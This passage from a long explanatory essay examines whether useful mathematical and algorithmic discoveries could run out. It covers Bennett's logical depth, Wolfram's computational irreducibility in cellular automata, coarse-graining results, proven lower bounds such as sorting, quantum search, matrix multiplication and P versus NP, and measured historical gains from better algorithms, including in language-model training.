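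A complete list of which programs halt is both useful in this sense and deep. Omega contains the same information in compressed form, but its bits are random and therefore shallow, so by this theorem it is not weakly useful. The compression removes the results of the computation, so anyone who wants an answer from Omega has to redo that work.

Deep objects can still be useless. Bennett gave the example of a pull-tab from a beer can, which he called trivial and worthless. It is deep because it could hardly exist without billions of years of evolution and a civilization that made beer. He also described a procedure that defines a string of *N* bits with a depth of about 2<sup>*N*</sup> steps, for suitable values of *N* above a few thousand. Deep strings therefore never run out, but these have no known use, and producing them would take an impossible amount of time and memory.

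### Why rarity does not set a limit

Even if nearly all mathematical truths are useless, people do not choose which ones to study at random. *Compression is all you need* (2026) argues that human mathematics differs from most possible formal deductions because people can compress it with layers of definitions, lemmas and theorems. For example, writing a million as 1 + 1 + 1 and so on takes a million 1s, but decimal notation needs only seven digits. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) recommends that AI systems exploring mathematics look for compressible areas because those are the most likely to be fruitful and explicable. A compressible theorem may still have no practical use. But because mathematicians search selectively, the proportion of useless truths among all truths is a poor guide to what they will find.

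The argument from noise also has a gap that does not depend on how well we search. Even if the share of useful truths among all truths of a given length shrinks toward zero as the length grows, there could still be infinitely many useful truths, just as powers of ten get ever rarer among the whole numbers but never run out.

As strings get longer, compressible ones likewise become a smaller share of the total but grow in number. Fewer than one 1,000-bit string in 2<sup>499</sup> has a program of half its length or less. But in a reasonably concise language, any string that ends in 600 zeros has such a program, and there are 2<sup>400</sup> of those, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Among 2,000-bit strings, the share with such a program is far smaller, but it includes the 2<sup>800</sup> strings that end in 1,200 zeros.

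The number of useful truths could be limited for other reasons. There might be only finitely many tasks worth doing, or a civilization might never be able to handle a statement longer than some fixed length. If that limit were a million bits, there would be fewer than 2<sup>1,000,001</sup> statements, which is still far too many for anyone to examine. The gap in the argument also doesn't show that useful truths are endless, since nobody needs 2<sup>400</sup> different strings that end in 600 zeros.

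## Computational irreducibility and the case for endless invention

The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram has given a reason to think that useful discoveries will never run out. He argues that even very simple systems behave in ways nobody can predict without running them, so there will always be more to discover.

### Rule 30

Wolfram's main evidence comes from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change color in steps according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, the grid is a single row of black and white cells, and a cell's next color depends only on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible color combinations, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

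Under rule 30, if a cell and its right neighbor are both white, the cell copies its left neighbor. Otherwise it takes the opposite of its left neighbor's color. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell in an endless white row develops like this:

- Row 0: 000010000
- Row 1: 000111000
- Row 2: 001100100
- Row 3: 011011110
- Row 4: 110010001

The middle cell of row 2 is white, for example, because that cell and its left neighbor were both black in row 1. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues with no known pattern.

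Each row can be two cells wider than the last, so working out row *n* in this way takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> cell updates, or a trillion for the millionth row. Some rules have a shortcut. Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbors is black. Starting from one black cell, this rule produces just two black cells in every row whose number is a power of 2. In row 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>), they have 2,097,151 white cells between them. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) note in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that writing down row *n* of rule 90 directly takes only about *n* steps. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 30.

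Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome substantially faster than by running it step by step.

### Wolfram's argument

The argument for endless discovery appears in full in Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024):

1. Everything that happens, from the weather to human thought, is a computation.
2. Above a very low threshold, all these computations are equally sophisticated. Wolfram calls this the principle of computational equivalence.
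3. A person or computer trying to predict a system is therefore no more sophisticated than the system, and cannot in general jump ahead of it.
4. Every irreducible system nevertheless has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, which are aspects of its behavior that people can work out with limited effort.
5. Science advances by finding these pockets, so there will always be "more to discover".

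Wolfram extends the argument to technology in *A New Kind of Science: A 15-Year View*, an essay on his 2002 book. He suggests that inventors describe what they want and search the set of all possible programs for one that does it, instead of designing one. He found rule 30 by running simple automata one after another, and he counts it among the best known generators of apparent randomness. Other searches required testing 100,000 cases, and some required trillions.

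In the 2024 essay, Wolfram also tested whether machine learning could find shortcuts. He trained a neural network with 59 layers and about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of an automaton running on a row 64 cells wide. He gave the network the first half of each example and trained it to predict the second. It usually succeeded when the behavior was simple, but when the behavior was complicated, it often got the pattern roughly right and missed the details. Further training seemed unlikely to help much.

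The network's failure is weak evidence that no shortcut exists. Applying the rule row by row predicts every cell correctly, and the network didn't learn that method, so it could also have missed a faster one.

### What mathematicians have proved

The principle of computational equivalence is a conjecture, and Wolfram writes that it "might not be true." The best evidence is that some very simple systems can run any program, as Turing's universal machine can. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, showed that three trivial rules, alternating along a row, can imitate a universal automaton called rule 110. But Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* lists the universality of rule 30 as an unsolved problem.

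The claim that nobody can jump ahead in general is much closer to a theorem. Computer scientists have proved that some tasks can be done in about *n*<sup>2</sup>(log *n*)<sup>2</sup> steps but not in about *n*<sup>2</sup>. A method that greatly sped up every program would speed up the programs for these tasks beyond that limit, which is impossible. Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that no universal machine can be made faster by more than a factor of about (log *n*)<sup>2</sup>. This result rules out a large speedup that works for every program, but any particular process, including rule 30, could still have a shortcut.

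Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest* lists three questions about rule 30's middle column, and in 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each. Does the column ever start repeating? Do black and white appear equally often on average? Does finding its *n*th cell take at least about *n* steps? Even if it does, there could be a method that finds the millionth cell in about a million steps instead of a trillion.

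Progress on these questions has been slow. Condrey (2026) proved in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that if rule 30 starts with a finite, nonzero number of black cells, no column ever settles on a single color. Nobody has yet ruled out that the middle column eventually alternates between black and white forever.

Part of the difficulty is defining irreducibility exactly. Under Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, a process is irreducible if every program that predicts it must produce, in order, something close to each earlier state. "Close" means that one fixed program can recover the true state from it in much less time than an average step of the fastest simulation takes. Requiring the exact states would be too strict, because a program could compute slightly altered versions of them and correct only the last one.

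They proved that no program can predict such a process more than a constant factor faster than the fastest step-by-step simulation. We can turn any program that predicts the process into a step-by-step simulation by adding the short calculation that recovers each state along the way. This simulation takes hardly any longer than the original program, so the original cannot be much faster than the best simulation.

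The theorem would be more useful if any function were known to satisfy the definition, but *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) says that proving even one irreducible function exists is still an open problem. Some suggested candidates look doubtful. One on the 2011 list was 2<sup>*n*</sup> written in decimal, but repeated squaring reaches 2<sup>1,024</sup> in ten multiplications without computing most of the smaller powers.

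Another candidate is Langton's ant, which walks on a grid of black and white squares. It turns right on black squares and left on white ones, and changes the color of each square as it leaves. If the grid starts out all white, the ant wanders with no apparent pattern for about 10,000 steps. It then repeats a sequence of 104 steps forever, moving away in a straight line, so simple arithmetic gives its position at any later time.

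Complicated behavior is not a reliable sign of irreducibility. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram describes systems that look complicated but have shortcuts, though he strongly suspects they are rare.

### Rule 110

More is known about rule 110, under which a white cell turns black if its right neighbor is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbors are black. Matthew Cook proved that it is universal. His original construction seemed to need exponentially more time than an ordinary computer, but *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) explains that Turlough Neary and Damien Woods reduced this to polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. They also proved that a computer can efficiently translate any problem solvable in polynomial time into a question about what rule 110 will do, which makes predicting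 rule 110 as hard as any of those problems.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes too far in taking this to mean that nobody can predict rule 110 without simulating each step in turn. Most computer scientists believe that some polynomial-time problems cannot be solved dramatically faster by dividing the work among many processors. If they are right, predicting rule 110 is one of those problems. But a shortcut could still reduce the work from *n*<sup>2</sup> steps to, say, *n*<sup>1.5</sup>.

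Some automata that are equally hard to predict in this sense have enormous shortcuts. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) shows how to build an automaton that imitates a Turing machine very slowly, for example taking *n*<sup>3</sup> steps to carry out *n* of the machine's steps. Anyone who knows how it works can run the Turing machine for 100 steps to learn what the automaton will have computed after a million steps.

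### Predictable summaries

Even if a system is irreducible in detail, people may be able to predict the parts they care about. Air molecules move chaotically, but a simple law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) uses this example to argue that Wolfram's message about unpredictability is misleading.

Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested this idea on all 256 rules. Using a method physicists call coarse-graining, they divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and replaced each block with a single cell, which loses information. They then looked for a second automaton that predicts the summarized row exactly, so that running the original for *N* steps and then summarizing gives the same result as summarizing first and running the second automaton for one step.

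In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld report finding such a summary for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both.

One success was rule 146, whose behavior looks random. They grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three were black. The summary then follows rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbors are black. A solid black stretch therefore loses one block from each end every three steps. If it fills exactly ten blocks, it disappears after 15 steps, regardless of the smaller patterns around it.

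The count of 240 overstates how predictable these systems are. Many of the rules were simple to begin with, and some of the summaries contain very little information. Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced rule 110 to rule 0, which turns every cell white, by marking only blocks that read 01010. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so the summary is blank after the start. They also found more detailed summaries of rule 110, but these keep its complicated behavior.

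In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) used a faster search to check every possible two-color summary with blocks of up to seven cells. They still found none for the same 16 rules, and many of the new summaries they found for other rules were again blank or solid black. Israeli and Goldenfeld argue in a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, that almost every automaton has a summary at a large enough scale. They suspect that they failed with the 16 rules only because they lacked computing power.

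### What the pockets are worth

These results support Wolfram's claim that complicated systems contain pockets of reducibility. Whether there are infinitely many depends on what counts as a pocket. In rule 30, the leftmost black cell moves one place left at every step, so anyone can predict that the cell two places to its left will be white at the next step, as will the cell three places to its left, and so on forever. If each of these predictions is a separate pocket, rule 30 has infinitely many, but they are worthless. No one has proved that an irreducible system must have infinitely many interesting pockets.

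Endless pockets of reducibility would lead to endless technology only if the pockets were useful, and an infinite number of shortcuts could include only a few that serve any purpose. The gas law helps engineers design many kinds of engine. Another regularity in the motion of air molecules might help them design a better one, or it might have no effect on anything they build. A shortcut can even do harm for some purposes. Rule 30 is a useful source of apparent randomness because nobody can see a pattern in its middle column, and a shortcut that predicted the column would make it less useful.

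Wolfram considers whether people might only ever want to know things that lie within the pockets of computational reducibility. He replies that many scientific questions remain unsolved and that we often face hard ones in nature whether we want to or not. Disease is a good example, but it shows only that some useful problems are hard, not that there are infinitely many.

The inventions Wolfram reports from his own searches mostly perform existing functions with fewer parts. He found a single axiom for logic that uses six operations, when the simplest known before had nine. He also found a Turing machine with two states and three symbols that was later proved universal, while the previous record was seven states and four symbols. Both are remarkable discoveries, but people could already do logic and build universal computers.

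If the principle of computational equivalence is true, it also limits what people can hope to discover. Wolfram concludes from it that there is no fundamentally "higher level of computation", and that artificial intelligence therefore needs only ordinary computation. On this view, people could keep finding new programs forever, but none would use a more powerful kind of computation than people already have.

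### Limits on prediction and control

Irreducibility also makes some capabilities harder to get. Wolfram expects it to limit how far anyone can control an economy and how many patients a single treatment can help. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026) similarly argues that rules for quantum technology are fragile if they are based only on prediction and no reliable shortcut exists. It treats the irreducibility of societies and legal systems as a working hypothesis, since nobody has shown it.

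An inventor who searches among irreducible programs has to run each candidate to see what it does. An hour-long test shows only how a program behaves during that hour, and it may do something else later, as Langton's ant does. A program whose future behavior nobody can predict may be too unreliable to count as a capability, even if it performs well in a test. Anyone trying to show that software is safe faces the same difficulty.

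However, people can often control a process without predicting it in detail. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast, by measuring the temperature and turning the heating on or off. This works because the room cools slowly enough for the heating to respond. If a mistake would do damage before anyone could correct it, as with a drug that causes permanent harm, people need to know the outcome in advance. Irreducibility could make that impossible, and so stop them from using an invention that would have worked.

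## Proved limits on what better algorithms can deliver

A better algorithm is often the quickest way to turn a mathematical discovery into a capability, because anyone with a computer can use it at once. But for some tasks, computer scientists have proved that no future algorithm could improve much on existing ones. Such a proof relies on a lower bound, which establishes that every algorithm of a stated type needs at least a certain amount of time, memory or communication. If a known algorithm nearly meets the bound, the task is close to saturation, meaning that further knowledge can't improve performance much.

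### Sorting

Suppose a program sorts a list by comparing two items at a time and learns only which of them comes first. Three items can be in six different orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders. Any such program therefore needs a third comparison for some lists of three items.

A list of *n* items has *n*! possible orders, where *n*! is 1 × 2 × 3 × … × *n*. Since *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> orders, a program that sorts by comparing pairs of items needs at least log<sub>2</sub>(*n*!) comparisons in the worst case. For a million items, that is about 18.49 million. Merge sort, which sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves, never needs more than about 18.95 million, so no future method of sorting by comparisons can reduce that worst case by more than about 2.5 percent.

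The bound does not cover programs that use the contents of the items instead of only comparing them. To sort a million six-digit numbers, radix sort puts each number into one of ten bins according to its last digit, gathers up the bins in order, and repeats this with the next digit to the left. After six rounds the list is in order, and the program has made six million placements and no comparisons. Any method must still read all million numbers, so using their digits can't reduce the work without limit.

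### Searching and sending messages

A quantum computer changes the rules more drastically. Suppose exactly one item in an unsorted list of *N* has some property, and the only way to find it is to look items up. An ordinary computer has to check about half the list on average. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that needs about 0.79√*N* look-ups. For a trillion items, that is about 785,000 instead of 500 billion.

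Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani had already proved that no quantum algorithm can find one item among *N* with fewer than about √*N* look-ups. A quantum computer can spread one look-up over many places, but the shares must add up to one, so after *T* look-ups some place has received a total share of at most *T*/*N*. The effect of a look-up on the computer's state depends on the square root of the share. Added together, these effects change the final state by at most about *T*/√*N* when the wanted item is put in that place. Until *T* is comparable to √*N*, the computer's output hardly depends on whether the item is there.

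Christof Zalka proved in 1999 that, for any given number of look-ups, no quantum algorithm has a better chance of success than Grover's. But both results assume the list has no useful order. If the list is sorted, an ordinary computer can find an item among a trillion in 40 look-ups by repeatedly halving the range.

In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate at which people can send data with as few errors as they like. For a given rate and amount of noise, this implies a minimum signal power. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and three colleagues designed error-correcting codes that, by their calculations, need only about 0.1 percent (0.0045 decibels) more power than this minimum when the blocks of data are long enough. In simulations with blocks of ten million bits, the gap was just under 1 percent (0.04 decibels). Better codes can therefore save almost no more power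 on this kind of channel, though engineers can still look for codes that work well with short blocks, and they can send data faster by using more power, more radio spectrum or more antennas.

### Matrix multiplication

For more than fifty years, nobody knew how fast matrices, which are tables of numbers, could be multiplied. The ordinary method for two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) traces its fall to 2.376 in 1990 and 2.371 in August 2026. The product has *n*<sup>2</sup> entries, so the exponent can't be less than 2, and many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be exactly 2.

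In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 2.25 for complex numbers. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound for every number system with the usual addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. On November 24 OpenAI proved that 2.25 is also the lowest possible exponent. Any circuit that multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices by ordinary arithmetic needs at least *n*<sup>2.25</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the minimum is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the ordinary method.

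The argument is much less direct than counting orders. As Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, it starts by supposing that some algorithm has a lower exponent. Anyone could then use that algorithm to repeatedly compress a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows.

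This ceiling also depends on the model of computation. Arithmetic circuits treat each number as a single unit, whereas a real computer can manipulate its individual bits. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), Gasarch notes that nobody has proved the bound for circuits that work on bits. A method that exploits the bits might still do better, just as radix sort can beat the lower bound for sorting by comparisons.

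### P versus NP

All of these proofs assume limits on what an algorithm can do with its input or how it can get information. A general program can do anything with the bits it receives, and for most useful problems nobody has proved a strong lower bound that covers every program. The best-known open question of this kind is whether P equals NP.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check all 44,850 pairs in a proposed group in a fraction of a second. But three billion users can form more than 10<sup>2,200</sup> groups of 300, so trying them all is impossible.

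Finding such groups, when the group size can grow with the network, is one of tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, as is coloring a map with three colors so that no neighboring countries match. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would provide one for every problem in NP. As of early December 2026, nobody had found such an algorithm or proved that none exists, so P versus NP remained open. Fortnow believes P and NP are different but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, because it would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including ones nobody has imagined.

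When researchers can't prove that certain problems are hard, they assume it and work out what follows. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2016), Fortnow wrote that some of these assumptions were quite strong but that computer scientists would probably not disprove them in the near future. One was a strong form of the exponential time hypothesis. The ordinary form concerns 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether true-or-false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The ordinary hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for *n* variables, where *c* is some fixed positive number.

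OpenAI disproved both forms in October 2026, the same month that the 3SUM hypothesis and a similar one about shortest paths were disproved. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch 2026) gives the new exponent as roughly *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), times an unspecified constant. This eventually becomes smaller than *cn* for any positive *c*, but very slowly. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would fall to half of *n* only when there were 2<sup>256</sup> variables. The new method is therefore a galactic algorithm, one that beats its rivals only on inputs too large ever to occur. It also gives no faster algorithm for some other NP-complete problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities.

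The failure of these assumptions is some reason to doubt that P and NP are different, but there is additional evidence that they are. Long, unsuccessful searches for faster algorithms supported all of these assumptions, including that one. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), Gasarch is more convinced by the fact that a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would make every problem in NP easy. He knew of no comparable result for the assumptions that failed.

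Even an answer to P versus NP might not settle which problems people can solve in practice. If P equals NP, the fastest algorithm for an NP-complete problem might still take *n*<sup>100</sup> steps, which is too many to run even for 100 items. If P and NP are different, every algorithm for an NP-complete problem must be slow on some inputs, but those might not be the inputs anyone cares about. Programs already solve many large instances of NP-complete problems that come up in industry.

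### The permanent and the determinant

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP are different. It concerns two formulas that turn a square table of numbers into a single number. If the table has rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, its determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a larger table with *n* rows, both formulas use the products formed by multiplying one entry from each row, with no two in the same column. The permanent is the sum of all *n*! such products. The determinant adds half of these products and subtracts the other half.

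The minus signs allow a shortcut that finds the determinant of a table with 100 rows in about a million steps. The best known method for the permanent takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps for a table with *n* rows, or about 10<sup>30</sup> steps for 100 rows.

In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that polynomial-size circuits can compute using only addition and multiplication. VNP contains sums of such formulas over exponentially many cases, and the permanent is among the hardest of these. Formally, Valiant conjectured that VP and VNP are different.

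Anthropic proved that the number of operations a circuit needs to compute the permanent grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup>. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI's bound, published the same day, has the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both proofs end with a diagonalization, the type of argument used to prove the halting problem undecidable.

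These bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of *n*, which is enough to separate VP from VNP. But they are far below 2<sup>*n*</sup>, and for tables of realistic size they rule out very little. If the constant in Anthropic's bound were 1, the bound would exceed *n*<sup>3</sup> only for tables with more than 134 million rows, and *n*<sup>10</sup> only for those with more than 2<sup>1,000</sup>. So it is still only an assumption that computing the permanent of a 100-row table is infeasible.

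The result does not settle P versus NP either, because algebraic circuits might be much weaker than ordinary computers. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, compare two similar questions. Deciding whether any input makes a simple logical circuit output "true" is NP-complete, but deciding whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero is easy, because a computer can try random numbers. The known implication runs the other way, from computers to algebra. According to *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026), a version of Valiant's conjecture is true if ordinary polynomial-size circuits cannot solve certain problems related to counting.

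The proofs have had little effect on expert opinion about whether P and NP are different. Aaronson had been 97 percent confident that they are. He lowered that to 95 percent when the exponential time hypothesis was disproved, then raised it to 96 percent after the proofs about VP and VNP.

### Problems that always need more time

Some lower bounds cover every possible program. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first version of the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. For any reasonable time limit, allowing somewhat more time makes more problems solvable. The earlier limit on speeding up all programs at once follows from this theorem.

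The proof uses another program that contradicts its input. Let E be a program that takes the text of any program *p*, *n* symbols long, and runs *p* on that text for *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. If *p* answers yes in that time, E answers no. Otherwise E answers yes. Suppose a program *q* always gave the same answers as E in only about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps. We could pad *q* with useless text until it was long enough to finish running on its own text within *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. Given the padded program, E would run it to the end and give the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption that *q* always agrees with E.

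The same construction works with *n*<sup>4</sup>, *n*<sup>5</sup> and so on, so there is no end to the problems that people could solve with more computing time. This is the nearest thing in the theory of algorithms to a guarantee of endless new tasks, although no one has any use for E's answers. The new tasks come from more or faster computers rather than from new knowledge, and at each level the theorem rules out a much faster method.

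Some problems that people did not invent for this purpose have similar limits. One is deciding whether statements in the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication are true. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any algorithm that can do this for every statement needs at least 2<sup>2<sup>*cn*</sup></sup> steps for some statements of length *n*, where *c* is a positive constant. An algorithm guaranteed to find the answer can therefore take too long to be useful.

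### Problems with no best algorithm

Manuel Blum's speedup theorem, published in 1967, seems to offer endless improvement through discovery, which the time hierarchy theorem does not. Blum proved that some problems have no best algorithm. For every program that solves such a problem, another is faster on all but finitely many inputs, by as much as was specified in advance. For example, there is a problem where, for every program that takes *t* steps, another takes at most log<sub>2</sub> *t* steps on all large enough inputs.

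The running times in Blum's construction are so long that we can keep taking logarithms of them forever. For example, the first program might take a number of steps equal to a tower of *n* twos, which is 2<sup>2<sup>2</sup></sup>, or 16, when *n* is 3. The next program might take a tower of *n* − 1 twos, the one after that *n* − 2, and so on. Each is exponentially faster than the one before it, and the list never ends because *n* can be as large as we like.

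Some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is another that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. Blum proved in 1971 that no mechanical procedure can find such a faster program for every program it is given. A civilization that cared about one of these problems might therefore go on needing new ideas.

But the improvements would not go on forever for any particular input, because the number of steps is a whole number and can decrease only finitely many times. The same is true of any finite collection of inputs. Later programs in the list save time only on larger and larger inputs, so a civilization that never handles inputs above some size would eventually gain nothing from them. Blum also built his problems to allow endless improvement, and nobody has shown that a task of practical importance allows it. With running times like these,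 even the improved programs would be far too slow to use.

### Algorithms that are already optimal

Leonid Levin described an algorithm in 1973 that goes almost to the opposite extreme. It applies to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number, and on large inputs it is as fast as the best possible program except for a constant factor. It works by trying every program:

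1. Run all possible programs side by side, giving each program of *k* bits a share of about 2<sup>−*k*</sup> of the computing time.
2. Whenever a program produces an answer, check it.
3. Stop at the first correct answer.

If the best program is *k* bits long and takes *t* steps, including the time to check its answer, Levin's search takes about 2<sup>*k*</sup> × *t* steps. The factor 2<sup>*k*</sup> doesn't grow with the size of the input, so computer scientists who ignore constant factors call the search optimal. So if P equals NP, people already have an algorithm that finds solutions to NP-complete problems in polynomial time whenever solutions exist.

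The constant makes the search useless for all but the shortest programs. A 1,000-bit program is only 125 characters long, but finding it this way multiplies the running time by about 2<sup>1,000</sup>, or 10<sup>301</sup>. A job the program could do in one second would take the search about 10<sup>301</sup> seconds, while the universe is less than 10<sup>18</sup> seconds old.

Marcus Hutter extended the idea in 2002 to problems whose answers are not easy to check. Hutter's algorithm searches for proofs that a program solves the problem within some time limit, and it runs the program with the best limit found so far. For large enough inputs, it takes at most about five times as long as any program that has such a proof, provided the time limit is quick to calculate. The enormous constant is now added to the running time instead of multiplying it. The algorithm must search through proofs in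 order of length, and if the one it needs is 1,000 bits long, it must first examine about 2<sup>1,000</sup> candidates.

Both algorithms are consistent with Blum's theorem. Levin's search needs answers that are easy to check, and the answers to Blum's problems are not. Hutter's guarantee covers only programs that have a suitable proof, so programs without one can still be faster.

Levin's and Hutter's algorithms are optimal only by a measure that ignores constants, even those large enough to make an algorithm unusable. A programmer who finds the right 1,000-bit program by insight saves a factor of 2<sup>1,000</sup> over Levin's search, although by that measure the search was already optimal. The sorting bound, however, counts the comparisons themselves, with no hidden constant, so it limits how many a discovery could save on an actual list.

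## What new algorithms have been worth in practice

For most tasks, nobody has proved a useful limit on how good future algorithms can be. Another way to judge the value of algorithmic discovery is to measure how much past discoveries have saved.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, grouped algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers into 113 families. Algorithms in the same family solve the same problem, as merge sort and bubble sort do. For 110 of the families, they compared the average yearly improvement in the algorithms with the improvement in computer chips between 1978 and 2017.

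| Size of input | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million items | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion items | 43% | 28% |

Better algorithms usually help more on larger inputs. For example, algorithms for finding the stored item most similar to a given one improved about 15-fold for 100 items, but about 4 million-fold for 100 million items.

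Just under half of the families barely improved, even for large inputs. Some of these may already have had an optimal algorithm, while others may have attracted little attention or remained intractable.

At the other extreme, 14 percent of families improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, because researchers replaced an exponential-time algorithm with a polynomial-time one. An example is finding which order of multiplying a chain of matrices takes the fewest arithmetic operations. A chain of 100 matrices has more than 10<sup>56</sup> possible orders, but the standard method finds the best one in about a million steps. A speedup this large is a new capability, since no computer could ever have tried all the orders.

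Progress has slowed since the 1970s, when researchers improved 34 percent of the algorithm families already known. Sherry and Thompson suggest that this is because some algorithms had reached their limits, the easy discoveries had already been made, or researchers had turned to approximate methods.

These figures leave out constant factors, so the real gains could be smaller. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing fuller step counts for the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of the families, and the improvements were almost the same size. Algorithms with enormous constants exist, but they seem to be exceptions among the methods that textbooks cover.

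### Integer programming

Sherry and Thompson measured only the worst case, which misses some of the most valuable progress. Integer programming is the problem of finding whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send on each route, that minimize a cost while satisfying a list of constraints. The general problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and no known algorithm is fast on every input. Yet the programs that companies use to solve it have improved enormously.

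*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a benchmark of 1,892 such problems. On the same hardware, commercial programs doubled in speed on this benchmark every 13 months for 21 years, a total speedup of about 700,000 times. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a similar estimate of 780,000 times between 1991 and 2015. Hardware became about 570,000 times faster over nearly the same period, so the combined speedup was around 450 billion times.

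Part of this gain came from old mathematics. A cutting plane is an extra constraint that excludes fractional solutions without excluding any whole-number ones. For example, if 2*x* + 2*y* is at most 3 and both numbers are whole, then *x* + *y* is at most 1. In 1958, Ralph Gomory published a general method for generating such constraints. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that, decades later, one commercial program became almost ten times faster in the version that used cutting planes.

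An algorithm with a better worst-case guarantee can also fail to be faster in practice. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs, in which fractions are allowed, in polynomial time. The older simplex method can take exponential time on specially constructed inputs, but it works well on real problems. Despite serious attempts, nobody has written a version of the ellipsoid method that performs satisfactorily on them.

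### Training language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, is the source of a widely cited estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train an AI language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could reproduce only a small part of this gain in small models. They removed improvements one at a time and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Multiplying the separate effects would give a 21.7-fold gain, but they measured only a 7.9-fold gain when they tested the improvements together.

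They found that the most important improvement, replacing LSTMs with transformers, was worth more at larger scales. LSTMs read text one piece at a time, while transformers can process a whole passage in parallel during training. In small experiments, the advantage of transformers grew from 7.9 to 29 times as the researchers raised the performance that both had to reach. For a computing budget typical of notable models in 2023, they estimate that the switch reduced the computing needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. The estimated total gain from all the changes is about 3,360 times.

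That total depends on a long extrapolation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho notes that an earlier version of the study extended its results across five orders of magnitude of computation. His 2024 analysis found little sign that algorithms became more valuable with scale. He now thinks both scale and better data matter, but the numbers may not fully add up.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, measured progress can continue without any new discovery. They consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, a technique that activates only part of the model at a time. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year, but all of that apparent progress comes from using the same invention with more computing power. The models stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout.

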